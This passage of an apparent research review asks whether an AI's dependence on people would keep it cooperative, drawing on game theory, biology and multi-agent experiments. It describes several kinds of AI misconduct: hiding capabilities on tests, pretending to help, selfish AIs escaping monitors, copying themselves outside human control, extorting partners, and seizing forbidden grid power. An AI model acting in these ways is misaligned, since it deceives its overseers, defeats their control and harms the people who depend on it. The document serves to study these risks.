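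A capable AI can avoid being halted by hiding its abilities only if capable AIs are fairly rare. Suppose people gain 10 by continuing with a weak AI and lose 20, on average, by continuing with a capable one. If the test misses 60 per cent of the capable AIs that hide their abilities, people will let AIs with low scores continue only if fewer than about 45 per cent of all AIs are capable. Otherwise they would do better to halt those AIs too.

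Within this limit, Mohseni finds that every capable AI hides its ability, including one that would treat people well. People can't tell such an AI from a dangerous one, so it expects them to halt it too. Concealment is therefore no evidence that an AI is misaligned. But this part of the result assumes that hiding is no worse for an aligned AI than for any other. An AI that valued honesty, or wanted people to make the decision for themselves, might lose more by hiding than it gained. The result is more convincing for an AI that doesn't care about people. Mohseni cites research by van der Weij and colleagues showing that people can already get language models to deliberately underperform on capability tests.

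Governments hide their strength for similar reasons, and both sides sometimes suffer badly for it. Before the war of 1904, Fearon explains, Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had far better intelligence and a plan of attack based on it. Japan could not prove this without weakening the plan, and Russia refused its repeated offers of compromise. People who underestimate an AI might also refuse a compromise they would accept if they knew its real strength.

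### What happened to horses and mitochondria

Horses show what can happen to workers who can't refuse or bargain. According to *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007), the number of horses and mules in the United States grew from about 21.5 million in 1900 to 26.5 million in 1915. By 1960, after machines had taken over farming and transport, it had fallen 88 per cent, to 3.1 million, and the earlier growth had given no sign of this decline.

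Horse numbers fell partly because people bred fewer of them. *Decline of Horses*, a newspaper article from the 1920s, reported that about half as many foals were born in 1924 as in 1918. On farms, 43 per cent of horses were at least ten years old and 11 per cent were under four. An AI could shrink a human population in the same way by limiting births.

Horse numbers had recovered to about 9.2 million by 2003, mainly because people enjoyed riding and keeping horses. In AI terms, this recovery came from alignment rather than dependence.

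The history of mitochondria is more encouraging in one respect, because almost all complex cells still have them or shrunken remnants of them. Mitochondria release energy from food, and they descend from bacteria that came to live inside other cells. Mohseni notes that most of their genes later moved to the host cell's nucleus, which put the host in control of them.

*The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* describes an exception, *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in the guts of animals. Its relatives in low-oxygen places have remnants of mitochondria that do much less than ordinary ones. *On the Origin of Iron/Sulfur Cluster Biosynthesis in Eukaryotes* reports that the only manufacturing job common to all the remnants studied is building iron-sulphur clusters, small components that many proteins need. *Monocercomonoides* builds these clusters using genes that probably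 came from bacteria.

The substitute seems to have appeared before the mitochondria were lost. *Fe–S cluster assembly in the supergroup Excavata* infers this from a close relative that has the same bacterial genes but still has a remnant of the mitochondrion. *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* confirms the complete loss in three species and dates it to about 100 million years ago.

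A supplier may therefore survive for a very long time because of a single job, and may even last for a while after a substitute arrives. But these cells didn't plan anything, whereas an AI could work out which job still made it depend on people and look for a substitute for that job.

### Whether states and economies would still serve people

Unlike horses, people can vote and own property. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these powers would weaken if AI took over most work, even if no AI tried to seize control. Economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people's labour and thought. Someone can buy a cup of coffee mainly because an employer needs her work and pays her for it. If AI did that work, she would lose her wage and, with it, her influence as a customer. A government funded by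 taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens were represented.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that labour has received about 60 per cent of American economic output for over a century, and that consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. These figures show that the economy relies on people, but not that this reliance makes it treat them well. Governments with sources of income other than taxes provide better evidence. Mohseni cites research by the political scientist Michael Ross to support the claim that states which depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. Norway is one exception. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive a government's loss of dependence on its people.

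Forced labour is a more serious difficulty for the argument. Russian landowners relied on serfs, and sugar planters relied on their labourers, but neither treated them well. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have done terrible things while relying on people. They argue that such societies eventually collapse if they fail to meet people's basic needs, and that this limit would disappear if AI did the work. Reliance on people may explain why a society keeps them alive, but it doesn't explain why some societies give them rights. The sugar colonies suggest that workers' freedom to go elsewhere matters as well.

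Some people would lose their influence much later than others. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of the population controls what the AI needs. Even if the AI is not aligned at all, this group stays above its pre-AI baseline until the AI can produce about 92 per cent of its output alone. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay above theirs when the AI can produce only half. The groups differ because Mohseni assumes that the majority has less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict.

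A loss of influence may not make people poorer. Matthew Barnett points out in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) that immigration can reduce the political and economic influence of a country's existing residents while making them better off. Kulveit and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford necessities. Their argument makes relative disempowerment plausible, but absolute disempowerment also requires that people lose their income or that necessities become too expensive.

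### Whether an AI that needs nobody would leave people alone

Barnett argues in the discussion below his post that people may have less to fear as they become less important. AIs could harm them more easily but would have less reason to do so. He compares people's future position with that of hunter-gatherers today, who almost never get in anyone's way. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, other people would have much more reason to oppose them.

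Suppose the AI in the town would need 50 units to drive everyone out, and would lose 60 to their interference if they stayed. It would gain 10 by driving them out. Years later, driving them out would take only 5 units, but they could do only 2 units of damage. The AI would lose 3 by doing so, so it leaves them alone. Barnett's argument holds with these figures. But if the AI could also use the town's land and electricity to produce another 8 units, it would gain 5 by driving them out. Hunter-gatherers lost most of their land to farmers and herders who wanted to use it.

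Even a weak threat can be worth removing if it lasts. If an AI with a discount factor of δ = 0.95 spends 2 units a year guarding the substation, it would spend up to 38 units to remove the people it guards against. Powell describes similar cases in which states prefer a war to paying for deterrence indefinitely.

Barnett recognises that people often kill wild animals without meaning to, for example by clearing forests, and that AIs might treat people similarly. He thinks people would fare better than animals because they can negotiate, make agreements and perhaps enhance their own abilities. He adds that AIs might adopt rules against harming weaker agents, since newer models will one day surpass them too. This gives AIs a selfish reason for restraint, but the rules could protect outdated AIs and leave people out.

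Steven Byrnes, replying to Barnett, expects the terms people can negotiate with AIs to get worse as people have less to offer and war becomes less risky for the AIs. Eventually, the AIs might offer people only a painless death in exchange for not resisting, which would still be better for both sides than a fight. Barnett answered that AIs would create so much wealth that people would be no worse off than if AI had never existed, even if the AIs extorted them, but he acknowledged that he had not fully defended this view. More total wealth doesn't guarantee people a share of it, so he would need to explain why the AIs would keep leaving them enough.

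Mohseni agrees with Barnett about an AI that can get what it wants without taking anything people have, but disagrees about one that outbids them for land and energy. If a unit of electricity earns the AI 50 cents and a household can afford only 20, the AI will get the electricity. Kulveit and colleagues warn that necessities could become unaffordable in this way even while the economy grows.

America's wild horses have faced this kind of competition. Kilby reports that until the 1960s people could kill them for pet food or to leave more grass for livestock. A 1971 law made the federal government responsible for the herds on its western land, where it now limits their numbers to prevent overgrazing. In March 2006 about 32,000 wild horses and burros lived on that land, 4,000 more than the official target, and another 26,000 lived in holding facilities.

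## Judging what competition among AI systems selects for

When many AIs compete for chips, electricity and customers, the types that spread fastest become common, whatever any single AI would have chosen.

Suppose two AIs run data centres in the town and share the same technicians. One of them opens a clinic that costs it 4 units a year and keeps the technicians healthy enough to raise each AI's output by 10. The AI that pays for the clinic gains 6, so it would open the clinic even if it considered only its own output. Its rival gains 10. If both AIs spend their gains on expansion, the rival grows faster and eventually runs most of the town's machines.

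Lo and Zhao prove a general version of this result for AI lineages. A lineage is a group of AI systems that share a way of behaving, such as the copies of one model family. If helping people benefits every lineage equally, it gives no advantage to the lineage that helps, even if all of them depend on people completely. For dependence to make machines kind, as Butler hoped, people also have to treat the helpful lineages better than the others.

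In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argued that competition could make the most influential AIs selfish. He thought that evolution produces altruism only in limited situations, that AI development isn't one of them, and that competition could weaken the safety measures that would otherwise restrain selfish AIs. Lo and Zhao describe a situation in which help can survive competition, and they work out what would end it.

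### How repairs can reward help

Lo and Zhao divide time into AI generations of three months to a year, about as long as it takes to train and deploy a new model. In a normal generation, each copy of an AI earns enough to pay for m copies in the next. A copy that helps people, perhaps by maintaining public infrastructure, gives up a fraction c of that growth. Lo and Zhao call such copies "aligned", meaning only that they do something useful for people, whatever their values.

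In each generation, a shock such as a fault in shared software or a power failure hits every copy in the lineage at once with probability p. The lineage can then restore h<sub>A</sub> copies for each one it had, and people can add another h<sub>H</sub> for each copy they choose to repair. People repair a copy that has helped them with probability s and one that hasn't with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they direct their repairs. At s = 1 they repair only helpful copies, and at s = 0.5 they are equally likely to repair either kind.

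Let m = 1.5, c = 0.2, s = 0.9, h<sub>H</sub> = 1 and h<sub>A</sub> = 0.1. Three lineages start with 100 copies each and go through nine normal generations and one shock.

| Share of copies that help | Growth in a normal generation | Growth in a shock | Copies after ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 1.5 | × 0.2 | 769 |
| 27.5% | × 1.42 | × 0.42 | **970** |
| All | × 1.2 | × 1 | 516 |

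The lineage in the middle row helps people. This slows its growth a little in normal times but greatly reduces its losses in the shock, so it ends up larger than the other two.

If people only repair AIs and never reward them in normal times, selection favours lineages in which the share of helpful copies is

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h<sub>A</sub>/h<sub>H</sub>)/r

Here r = 2s − 1, the gap between a helpful copy's chance of repair and an unhelpful copy's. The first term is the value of the insurance, which rises when shocks are more frequent and falls when helping is more burdensome. The formula then subtracts one amount because people sometimes repair copies that did not help them, and another because the lineage can partly repair itself. If the result is negative, selection favours no help.

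With shocks in one generation out of ten (p = 0.1) and the other values as above, the share is 0.5 − 0.1125 − 0.1125, or about 0.28. It falls to zero if either people's accuracy drops below about 78 per cent or h<sub>A</sub>/h<sub>H</sub> rises to about 0.34. At that ratio, the lineage can restore only about a third as many copies as people can, so help can disappear long before an AI is self-sufficient.

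People can get much more help by rewarding it in normal times. Suppose they give extra resources to the copies they favour, again with 90 per cent accuracy. If those resources are worth at least a quarter of a copy's normal growth, they make up for what the copy loses by helping, and selection favours lineages in which every copy helps.

### How the advantage of helping can disappear

A lineage could put resources into repair robots instead of helping people. In the example, each unit of growth that it gives up to help people brings back four extra units after a shock (rh<sub>H</sub>/c = 4). Suppose the lineage starts with no ability to repair itself but can give up growth to build robots that do repairs. If each unit given up for robots brings back fewer than four, selection favours a lineage in which about 39 per cent of copies help people and none build robots. If it brings back more than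 four, selection favours building robots and not helping people. Near that point, the lineage gives up about 8 per cent of its growth to protect against shocks in either case, but a small improvement in robots can shift all of those resources from people to robots.

Helpful copies can also disappear because there are too many AIs. If the same technicians look after twice as many machines, each machine gets half as much repair. In the example, the share of helpful copies then falls from 28 to 16 per cent, and it reaches zero at about 3.4 times the original number of machines. The AIs in the example could keep growing in number without any human repairs, so the loss would eventually become permanent. This problem applies to work like replacing failed drives, but matters less for software faults, since one patch can restore every copy.

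Somebody also has to find out which AIs have been helpful. Checking takes effort, and people who don't check may enjoy the benefits anyway. If checkers are right 90 per cent of the time and everyone else repairs AIs at random, selection in the example favours any help only when more than 71 per cent of people check. Lo and Zhao find that when everyone benefits equally from helpful AIs, checking gradually dies out. If checkers keep enough of the benefit for themselves, checking can spread, but only once enough people already do it.

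This part of the model is less convincing than the rest because it treats checking as a trait people inherit. But a town can pay inspectors out of taxes, and Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions could change the result.

### Whether the help would be enough

Selection may favour some help but not enough for people to survive. In Lo and Zhao's model, helpful copies add to human population growth and unhelpful copies reduce it, and both effects become stronger as AIs outnumber people. Let β<sub>+</sub> be the strength of the benefit and β<sub>−</sub> the strength of the harm. If AIs can multiply faster than people without human help, and their influence can grow without limit, people survive in the long run only if the share of helpful copies is above

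β<sub>−</sub>/(β<sub>+</sub> + β<sub>−</sub>)

If the benefit and the harm are equally strong, more than half of the copies must help, so 28 per cent would not save anyone. If the benefit is three times as strong as the harm, any share above a quarter is enough.

Luck can decide the outcome when a larger human population can do more repairs. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 histories that began identically but had different shocks. In 52 per cent of them, the share of helpful copies rose above the required level within ten human generations. Early shocks improved people's chances by holding back the AIs while the human population and its capacity for repairs were still growing.

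In this model, an AI population that can't restore itself at all cannot drive the human population to zero. As the AIs harm people, fewer people are left to repair them, so each shock destroys more of the AIs. The harm then declines and people recover. This happens even if the AIs are not helpful enough to sustain human growth. It also doesn't require any AI to foresee the danger.

The protection is real but limited. In one simulation, people declined, recovered when the AIs collapsed, and then faced a growing AI population again. The model also lets the human population recover however small it gets, whereas a few hundred scattered survivors might not recover. And the model describes gradual harm, so it doesn't cover a case where a fully dependent AI kills everyone in a day and collapses too late to help them.

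Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 combinations of values for AIs that can't restore themselves. Selection favoured enough help in only 2.4 per cent of them, but in 36.4 per cent when people also gave the copies they favoured a 20 per cent bonus in normal times. The ranges of values are illustrative, so neither number is a forecast, but the difference suggests that steady rewards promote help more than repairs after rare disasters do.

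### When selfish AIs can take over

Mohseni studies penalties instead of repairs. Suppose an aligned AI leaves people a share x<sub>a</sub> of its resources, while a selfish one leaves them nothing. Monitors catch a selfish AI with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. The monitors may be inspectors, but a developer that retires a bad model or a customer who leaves it has the same effect. If AIs grow in proportion to what they keep, selfish AIs can spread when

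σq < x<sub>a</sub>

With x<sub>a</sub> = 0.2, σ = 0.5 and q = 0.8, a selfish AI loses 0.4 on average and keeps 0.6. An aligned AI keeps 0.8, so the selfish ones die out.

The result changes if the monitors come from the AI population itself, because selfish monitors don't report other selfish AIs. If a fraction z of the AIs are selfish, the chance of catching one falls from its starting value q<sub>0</sub> to q<sub>0</sub>(1 − z). There is then a tipping point at

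z = 1 − x<sub>a</sub>/(σq<sub>0</sub>)

which is one half when q<sub>0</sub> = 0.8. If 40 per cent of the AIs are selfish, each keeps 0.76 on average, still less than an aligned AI keeps, and their numbers fall. If 60 per cent are selfish, each keeps 0.84, and they take over.

More generous AIs are easier to displace. If the aligned AIs left people 0.3 instead of 0.2, the tipping point would fall to one quarter. Monitors from outside the AI population would remove the tipping point, but in the original example they would still have to catch at least 40 per cent of selfish AIs. Catching them may become harder as AIs get better at hiding what they do.

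A population of AIs isn't safe for people just because every AI in it cares about them somewhat. Each AI benefits, by its own values, when another gives people something, so the AIs that care less leave the giving to those that care more, keep more resources and grow faster. Mohseni proves that if even one AI with resources cares too little, people's share eventually falls to or below the level that restores their pre-AI baseline, so one very well-aligned AI would not be enough to protect them.

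Harsher penalties don't always help. Lo and Zhao consider what happens when people restrict the copying of AIs they judge unhelpful, but misjudge one in ten. In their example, an AI's growth falls by 10 per cent if it helps people, 15 per cent if it pretends to help, and 20 per cent if it copies itself outside human control.

| Growth lost by an AI that people judge unhelpful | Type of AI that grows fastest |
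|---|---|
| 10% | Openly unhelpful |
| 30% | Genuinely helpful |
| 90% | Pretends to help |

At the maximum penalty, genuinely helpful AIs lose 9 per cent of their remaining growth to mistaken penalties, while pretenders avoid penalties. Genuinely helpful AIs win only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. If people misjudged only one AI in twenty and pretending still reduced growth by 15 per cent, genuinely helpful AIs would win even at the maximum penalty, so improving the checks is safer than raising the penalty.

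Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, also found that too little or too much governance could lead to domination or leave both people and AIs with few benefits. In the simulations, though, the two could also settle into a stable relationship that benefited both. This is more hopeful than Mohseni's result, but it answers a different question. Chakraborty assumes that people and AIs supply each other's needs and tests whether their relationship is stable. The model doesn't establish that competition among AIs would preserve the behaviour the relationship depends on.

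### How plants deal with cheating bacteria

Peas, clover and other legumes have a similar problem with bacteria called rhizobia. The bacteria live in nodules, small growths on the plant's roots, where they turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. The plant feeds them carbon in return. Bacteria that take the carbon but supply little nitrogen may multiply faster than the others.

Biologists distinguish two defences. *Partner choice* means forming nodules mainly with good bacteria. *Sanctions* mean cutting supplies to bacteria that perform badly inside the nodules, as *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* explains. The experiments in *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* showed that peas can't pick out the better bacteria before the nodules form, so they rely on sanctions. People may be in a similar position with a new AI model if its faults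 appear only after they have started using it.

Underwood and Poole (2026), in *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*, tested how well these sanctions work. They gave peas different proportions of a good strain of bacteria and a weaker strain that supplied about 43 per cent as much nitrogen. They then measured nodule size, which indicates how much carbon the plant provides. The weaker strain's nodules were small when it was rare, but grew almost as large as the good strain's when it occupied most of the root. In a second experiment, they divided each plant's roots between two pots, with one strain in each. The plants still gave less to the weaker strain, so they must compare nodules across the whole root system.

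Bad partners can therefore escape punishment by becoming common, as they do in Mohseni's model, but for a different reason. Underwood and Poole think the plant relaxes its sanctions because it can't get enough nitrogen from the few good nodules. Similarly, if people relied on AIs to run hospitals and power grids, and nearly all the available AIs were selfish, people might be unable to switch them off, even if honest monitors showed exactly which ones to punish.

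Sanctions also have to respond to small differences between partners. Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020), in *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?*, point out that rhizobia could otherwise gain by supplying slightly less nitrogen. Underwood and Poole found that peas gave less to a strain that supplied 67 per cent as much nitrogen as the best one when the best one was also present, but not when the only other strain was worse. People who judge an AI by comparing it with its competitors might likewise tolerate a mediocre one if the others are worse.

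Cheats may also escape punishment when they are grouped with good partners. *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia* reports that peas punish whole nodules rather than single cells, so a poor strain can escape if it shares a nodule with a good one. Other studies of legumes have found more selective punishment. Similarly, a customer who can only keep or cancel a service that many AIs provide together cannot drop a poor AI without dropping the good ones.

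The host's weakness in this comparison is that it adapts slowly. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* notes that the bacteria can divide within hours while a plant takes months or years to reproduce, so new cheats are much more likely to arise among the bacteria. Lo and Zhao estimate that AIs go through 25 to 120 generations in one human generation. People can respond faster than plants because they can change their rules within a generation, but laws may still take longer to change than models.

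A partnership can decay when one side finds another source of what it needs. For *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown* (2026), Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues grew clover with bacteria from plots fertilised with nitrogen for 33 years and from plots that had received none. Clover's usual partner was about a third as common in the fertilised field soil. Genes that make the bacteria poorer partners were more than 28 times as common in the nodules of clover grown with that soil. The two changes contributed about equally to the clover's loss of growth. The parallel with AI is loose, because the plants had the other source of nitrogen but the bacteria became worse partners, whereas an AI that buys repair robots would both have the new source and change its behaviour.

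### How closely AI systems resemble organisms

Boudry and Friederich challenge Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* by pointing out that companies decide which AI models to train, sell and retire, whereas nobody breeds soil bacteria. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry says that evolution doesn't by itself make AIs selfish or dangerous, because the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which AIs reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which AIs spread through open competition.

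The objection is a good one for today's commercial models, which are much closer to farm animals than to wild ones. But breeders select for what they want, and if the owner of the town's data centre wants low costs, it may choose an AI that saves money at the technicians' expense. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that breeders have to judge complex AIs by their behaviour, and that behavioural tests can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, an ability that could let AIs escape the breeder's control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction but want measurable thresholds, so that regulators can tell when an AI system has become able to evolve.

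AI copies may also act together in a way separate organisms don't. Lo and Zhao's insurance works because some copies help while others don't. If every copy in a lineage behaves alike, only the top and bottom rows of the table are possible, and the lineage that never helps wins by 769 copies to 516. Helping would win only if the lineage's capacity for self-repair were below about 2.4 per cent of people's, instead of 34 per cent. Copies of one model share the same weights, so this version, which is less favourable to people, may be closer to the truth.

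The speed of selection matters too. Lo and Zhao simulated what happens after people stop controlling which AIs reproduce. With 50 AI generations to each human one, the AIs typically took between 12 and 45 human generations to get close to the share of help that selection favoured. That is at least three centuries, in which companies or the AIs could redesign everything many times. Selection can be much faster when people don't reward help at all. If helping reduces an AI's growth by 5 per cent, the ratio of helpful to unhelpful AIs falls by about 92 per cent in one human generation.

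The problem of shared benefits would disappear if each AI's success depended on the success of the particular people it served. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, imagines personal AI devices whose algorithms parents pass on to their children's devices. An AI that helped its owners raise more children would leave more copies of itself, and a rival that did nothing could not share the benefit. But this selection would favour whatever increased the number of children, even if it made the family less free or less happy.

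## Testing the predictions on learning agents

Researchers can test parts of these theories on artificial agents, whose needs they can set exactly. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different actions and gradually comes to choose those that bring more reward. Nobody has to tell it to trade or fight, and it gives no weight to other agents' welfare, so it is a fair stand-in for the AI in the town. Language models are a less exact match, because companies have trained them on human writing and taught them to avoid harm.

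### Fighting and trading

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built a game called Gathering, in which two agents collect apples worth one point each. An agent can also fire a beam at the other, which earns no points, but two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. The researchers varied how fast the apples grew back and how long a removed agent stayed away. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more when apples were scarce and when each removal lasted longer.

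An agent in Gathering gets nothing from its rival, and its only reason not to fire is that firing takes time it could spend collecting apples. In Wolfpack, another of the researchers' games, two agents hunt prey, and both score if they are close together when one of them catches it. The agents hunted together more often when the researchers raised the reward for doing so. They benefit from each other, but neither can hurt or confine the other. We therefore can't tell from the two games whether needing a partner makes an agent less violent.

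*Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023) describes four agents with a reason to trade. Fruit grows on one side of their world and greens on the other. An agent earns 1 point for eating both at once and 0.1 for eating either alone. At night it loses up to 10 points a step unless it stays near a campfire, so it usually has time to gather only one kind of food. After about 55,000 rounds of training, the agents began to trade at the fire. Two agents would each drop half a unit of food, swap places and pick up what the other had left.

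The agents also learned to guard against cheating. When the researchers took control of one agent and made it try to grab food without giving anything in return, its partner always withdrew its offer. Outsiders could steal more easily, and the researchers stole from seven of the eight trading pairs this way.

To make the agents less dependent on each other, the researchers cut the night penalty from 10 to 3, which made it practical for an agent to stay out and gather both foods itself. Trade fell, which fits the prediction that an AI gives up less in exchange for help as it becomes more independent. But the agents earned less in total than under the harsher penalty, because they settled into gathering alone and never discovered that trading would earn them more. The change also reduced the time they spent together at the fire, and Garbus and Pollack think agents need that time to discover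 trade, so lower dependence may explain only part of the fall in trade.

In one trial, an agent with plenty of greens left some for a rival before trading with a third agent. When the researchers prevented this gift, the rival stood in the way and spoiled the trade. Garbus and Pollack compare the gift to tolerated theft, in which an animal gives up food that isn't worth defending. The rival gave nothing in return, so the agent's only reason to leave it greens was the damage the rival could do. An AI could pay the technicians for the same reason, since they could burn down a substation.

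Garbus and Pollack also describe an earlier experiment by Johanson and colleagues, in which agents bartered apples for bananas. The agents lowered their prices when they met competing offers, and prices followed supply and demand. But the simulation carried out every accepted trade automatically. When the agents could only drop goods and pick them up, they learned not to give anything away and no trade developed. The bartering therefore relied on perfect enforcement, which the technicians would not have against a powerful AI.

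### When it pays to keep a partner healthy

Mazzolini and Celani (2019) came closer to varying dependence directly in *Generosity, Selfishness and Exploitation as Optimal Greedy Strategies for Resource Sharing*. They studied a game based on vampire bats, which feed roost-mates that failed to find blood. They solved the game mathematically and did not train agents to play it.

Two players each care only about their own food. Each night, one of them, chosen at random, looks for food and either splits it equally or keeps a larger share. A partner who gets too little becomes too weak to find food on its own turn, and then both go hungry permanently.

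Let D be the chance that the partner has to find the food on a given night. This is how much the stronger player, which goes out more often, depends on the weaker one. Let k measure its greed, so that k = 0.5 means keeping three quarters of the food instead of half. If half the food keeps the partner healthy but the smaller share does not, the stronger player does best by sharing equally when

δ > k/(D + k)

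At k = 0.5, a player whose partner takes half the turns shares equally if δ is above 0.5. If the partner takes only one turn in ten, δ has to be above 0.83, and if it takes one in a hundred, above 0.98. Dependence protects the partner here, but a stronger player that depends less on its partner has to be more patient to share equally.

The weaker player may keep sharing equally even when the stronger one doesn't. If the weaker player takes one turn in ten and δ is between about 0.56 and 0.83, the stronger player keeps three quarters of the food it finds, while the weaker one splits its own finds equally. The weaker player still gets a quarter of most meals, so it gains by keeping the stronger player healthy.

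The result changes when food is so plentiful that a quarter of it is enough to keep the partner healthy. The stronger player then always takes three quarters, however patient or dependent it is. This matches the prediction for a ruler who can demand a fixed amount. But the partner can't leave, refuse or fight back, and the stronger player can't lock it up or replace it, so the game compares only two ways of dividing food.

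### Agents that learn to farm

Agents can also learn to look after a living supply without any instruction. In *Emergence of Agriculture in an Artificial Society of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues placed four agents in a world with three kinds of plants. A nutritious crop gives a large reward, but a useless weed crowds it out. A wild plant gives a small reward and grows back by itself. The agents can harvest plants, protect them, and carry seeds and water. They trained for a million episodes, each lasting about 25 years, with a summer and a winter every year.

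The researchers varied how quickly the wild plant grew and how patient the agents were. Farming appeared only when wild food was scarce and the agents were patient. With a discount factor of δ = 0.999, a reward one year (40 steps) away keeps about 96 per cent of its value. At δ = 0.9 it would keep less than 2 per cent, so an agent would have little reason to plant.

The successful agents began as foragers. Over about half a million episodes, they learned to clear weeds in summer and to spread seeds and water in winter. They moved around less and almost stopped eating wild food. This supports the prediction that a patient agent will maintain a supply it can harvest repeatedly. The agents tended only the plant that fed them, and they destroyed the weed because it got in the way.

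Plants are a poor model of people in that they can't protest by refusing to grow, so the agents had no reason to threaten them, bargain with them or stop them from organising. The experiment therefore shows that need and patience can lead an agent to farm, but not that it would choose farming over paying suppliers who can refuse.

Hamon and colleagues also made wild food gradually scarcer during training and then restored it. The agents took up farming when wild food became scarce and kept farming after it returned. But farming was still more rewarding than foraging in this world, so the agents never met a better substitute for their crop. The result therefore does not show that an AI used to relying on people would keep them after robots arrived. In a simplified mathematical version, farmers do return to foraging once wild food becomes plentiful enough.

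Farming did not develop in groups of more than about five agents. Some agents ate the crop without tending it, which left less of the harvest for those that did the work. Even if the crop is shared equally, an agent that tends it gets a quarter of what it grows in a group of four but only a twentieth in a group of twenty. A ruler with an encompassing interest would not have this problem.

The limit disappeared when the researchers let successful agents produce copies that inherited their behaviour. Cheats could produce copies under the same rules, but farming still spread, and the population grew to the researchers' maximum of 32. AI systems are easy to copy, so a large number of them might manage a shared supply that the same number of separate learners would ruin.

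### Learning to extort

An agent can make a partner accept bad terms without using physical force. The standard test of this is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Each player does better in a single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Extortion in this game is a strategy that makes cooperation the other player's best reply while the extortioner takes most of the gain.

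*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) explains why extortion works on an agent that only learns to improve its own score. Such an agent gains by giving in, even though the extortioner gains more. It could resist if it understood that the extortioner can also change, and punished the extortioner until it did. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) reports that agents trained against these simple learners learn to extort them on their own.

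In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that two agents that had learned to extort became more cooperative when trained against each other. To produce the extortioners, they first trained an agent against many fixed strategies, so that it learned to work out how its opponent played and adapt within a game of 100 rounds. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, forcing it to cooperate on unfair terms.

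This supports the idea that how one agent treats another depends on the leverage each has over the other. The frozen agent could adjust to its opponent's demands, but it couldn't learn from one game to the next that giving in encouraged more of them. People dealing with a capable AI might be in the same position if they adapted to each of its offers and had no way to change how it bargained. The hopeful half of the result is less relevant to them because the two extortioners had the same abilities and payoffs, and neither could replace the other.

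A learner can even accept less than it would get by refusing. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), two language-model agents that learned from their own scores ended up defecting against each other, and each earned 1 point a round. When one agent instead learned to influence how the other learned, it earned 3.96 points a round and its opponent earned only 0.1, less than the opponent would have earned by always defecting. Bargaining theory assumes that people reject any deal worse than no deal, but a clever enough partner may be able to train a learner to accept one.

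### Bystanders who supply nothing

An AI may help one person at another's expense. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help a user in a small grid while a bystander pursued its own goals. The assistant could move boxes that blocked the way. The researchers measured each person's empowerment, meaning how much that person's actions affected the state of the grid three steps later.

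The assistant's aim was either to work out the user's goal and help achieve it, or to increase the user's empowerment without guessing any goal. The experiment tested whether each kind of assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant that moved at random. Each row of the table covers 100 random layouts.

| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses power when the assistant helps with the user's goal | Bystander loses power when the assistant increases the user's empowerment |
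|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 49% | 43% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 61% | 56% |
| Move any box | 58% | 31% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 96% | 27% |

An assistant working towards the user's goal froze the bystander whenever it moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference. The assistant that increases empowerment already models the bystander as moving at random, so it has less reason to stop the bystander. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left it trapped because the user never needed to go there.

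The researchers also tried an assistant that counted both people's empowerment equally. This change increased the bystander's power in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost power, and made no significant difference in the rest. Caring about the bystander helped, as the theory of alignment predicts, but the user earned less as a result.

The bystander in these experiments gives the assistant no help and follows a fixed plan, so the assistant risks nothing by freezing it. Adding a door that only the bystander can open could test the effect of dependence. If the assistant still froze the bystander and released it only when the door needed opening, dependence would have preserved the assistant's access to help while giving the bystander little freedom.

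### Language models that can share or seize

Some survival games let language models take what people need. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) put four copies of a model in a simulation where each loses one unit of power a turn and has to last 13 turns. The copies can draw from a shared battery, give each other power or take 10 units from a grid that serves homes and hospitals. The instructions forbid using the grid and call it "a major ethical violation". The researchers tested 11 models in 570 runs.

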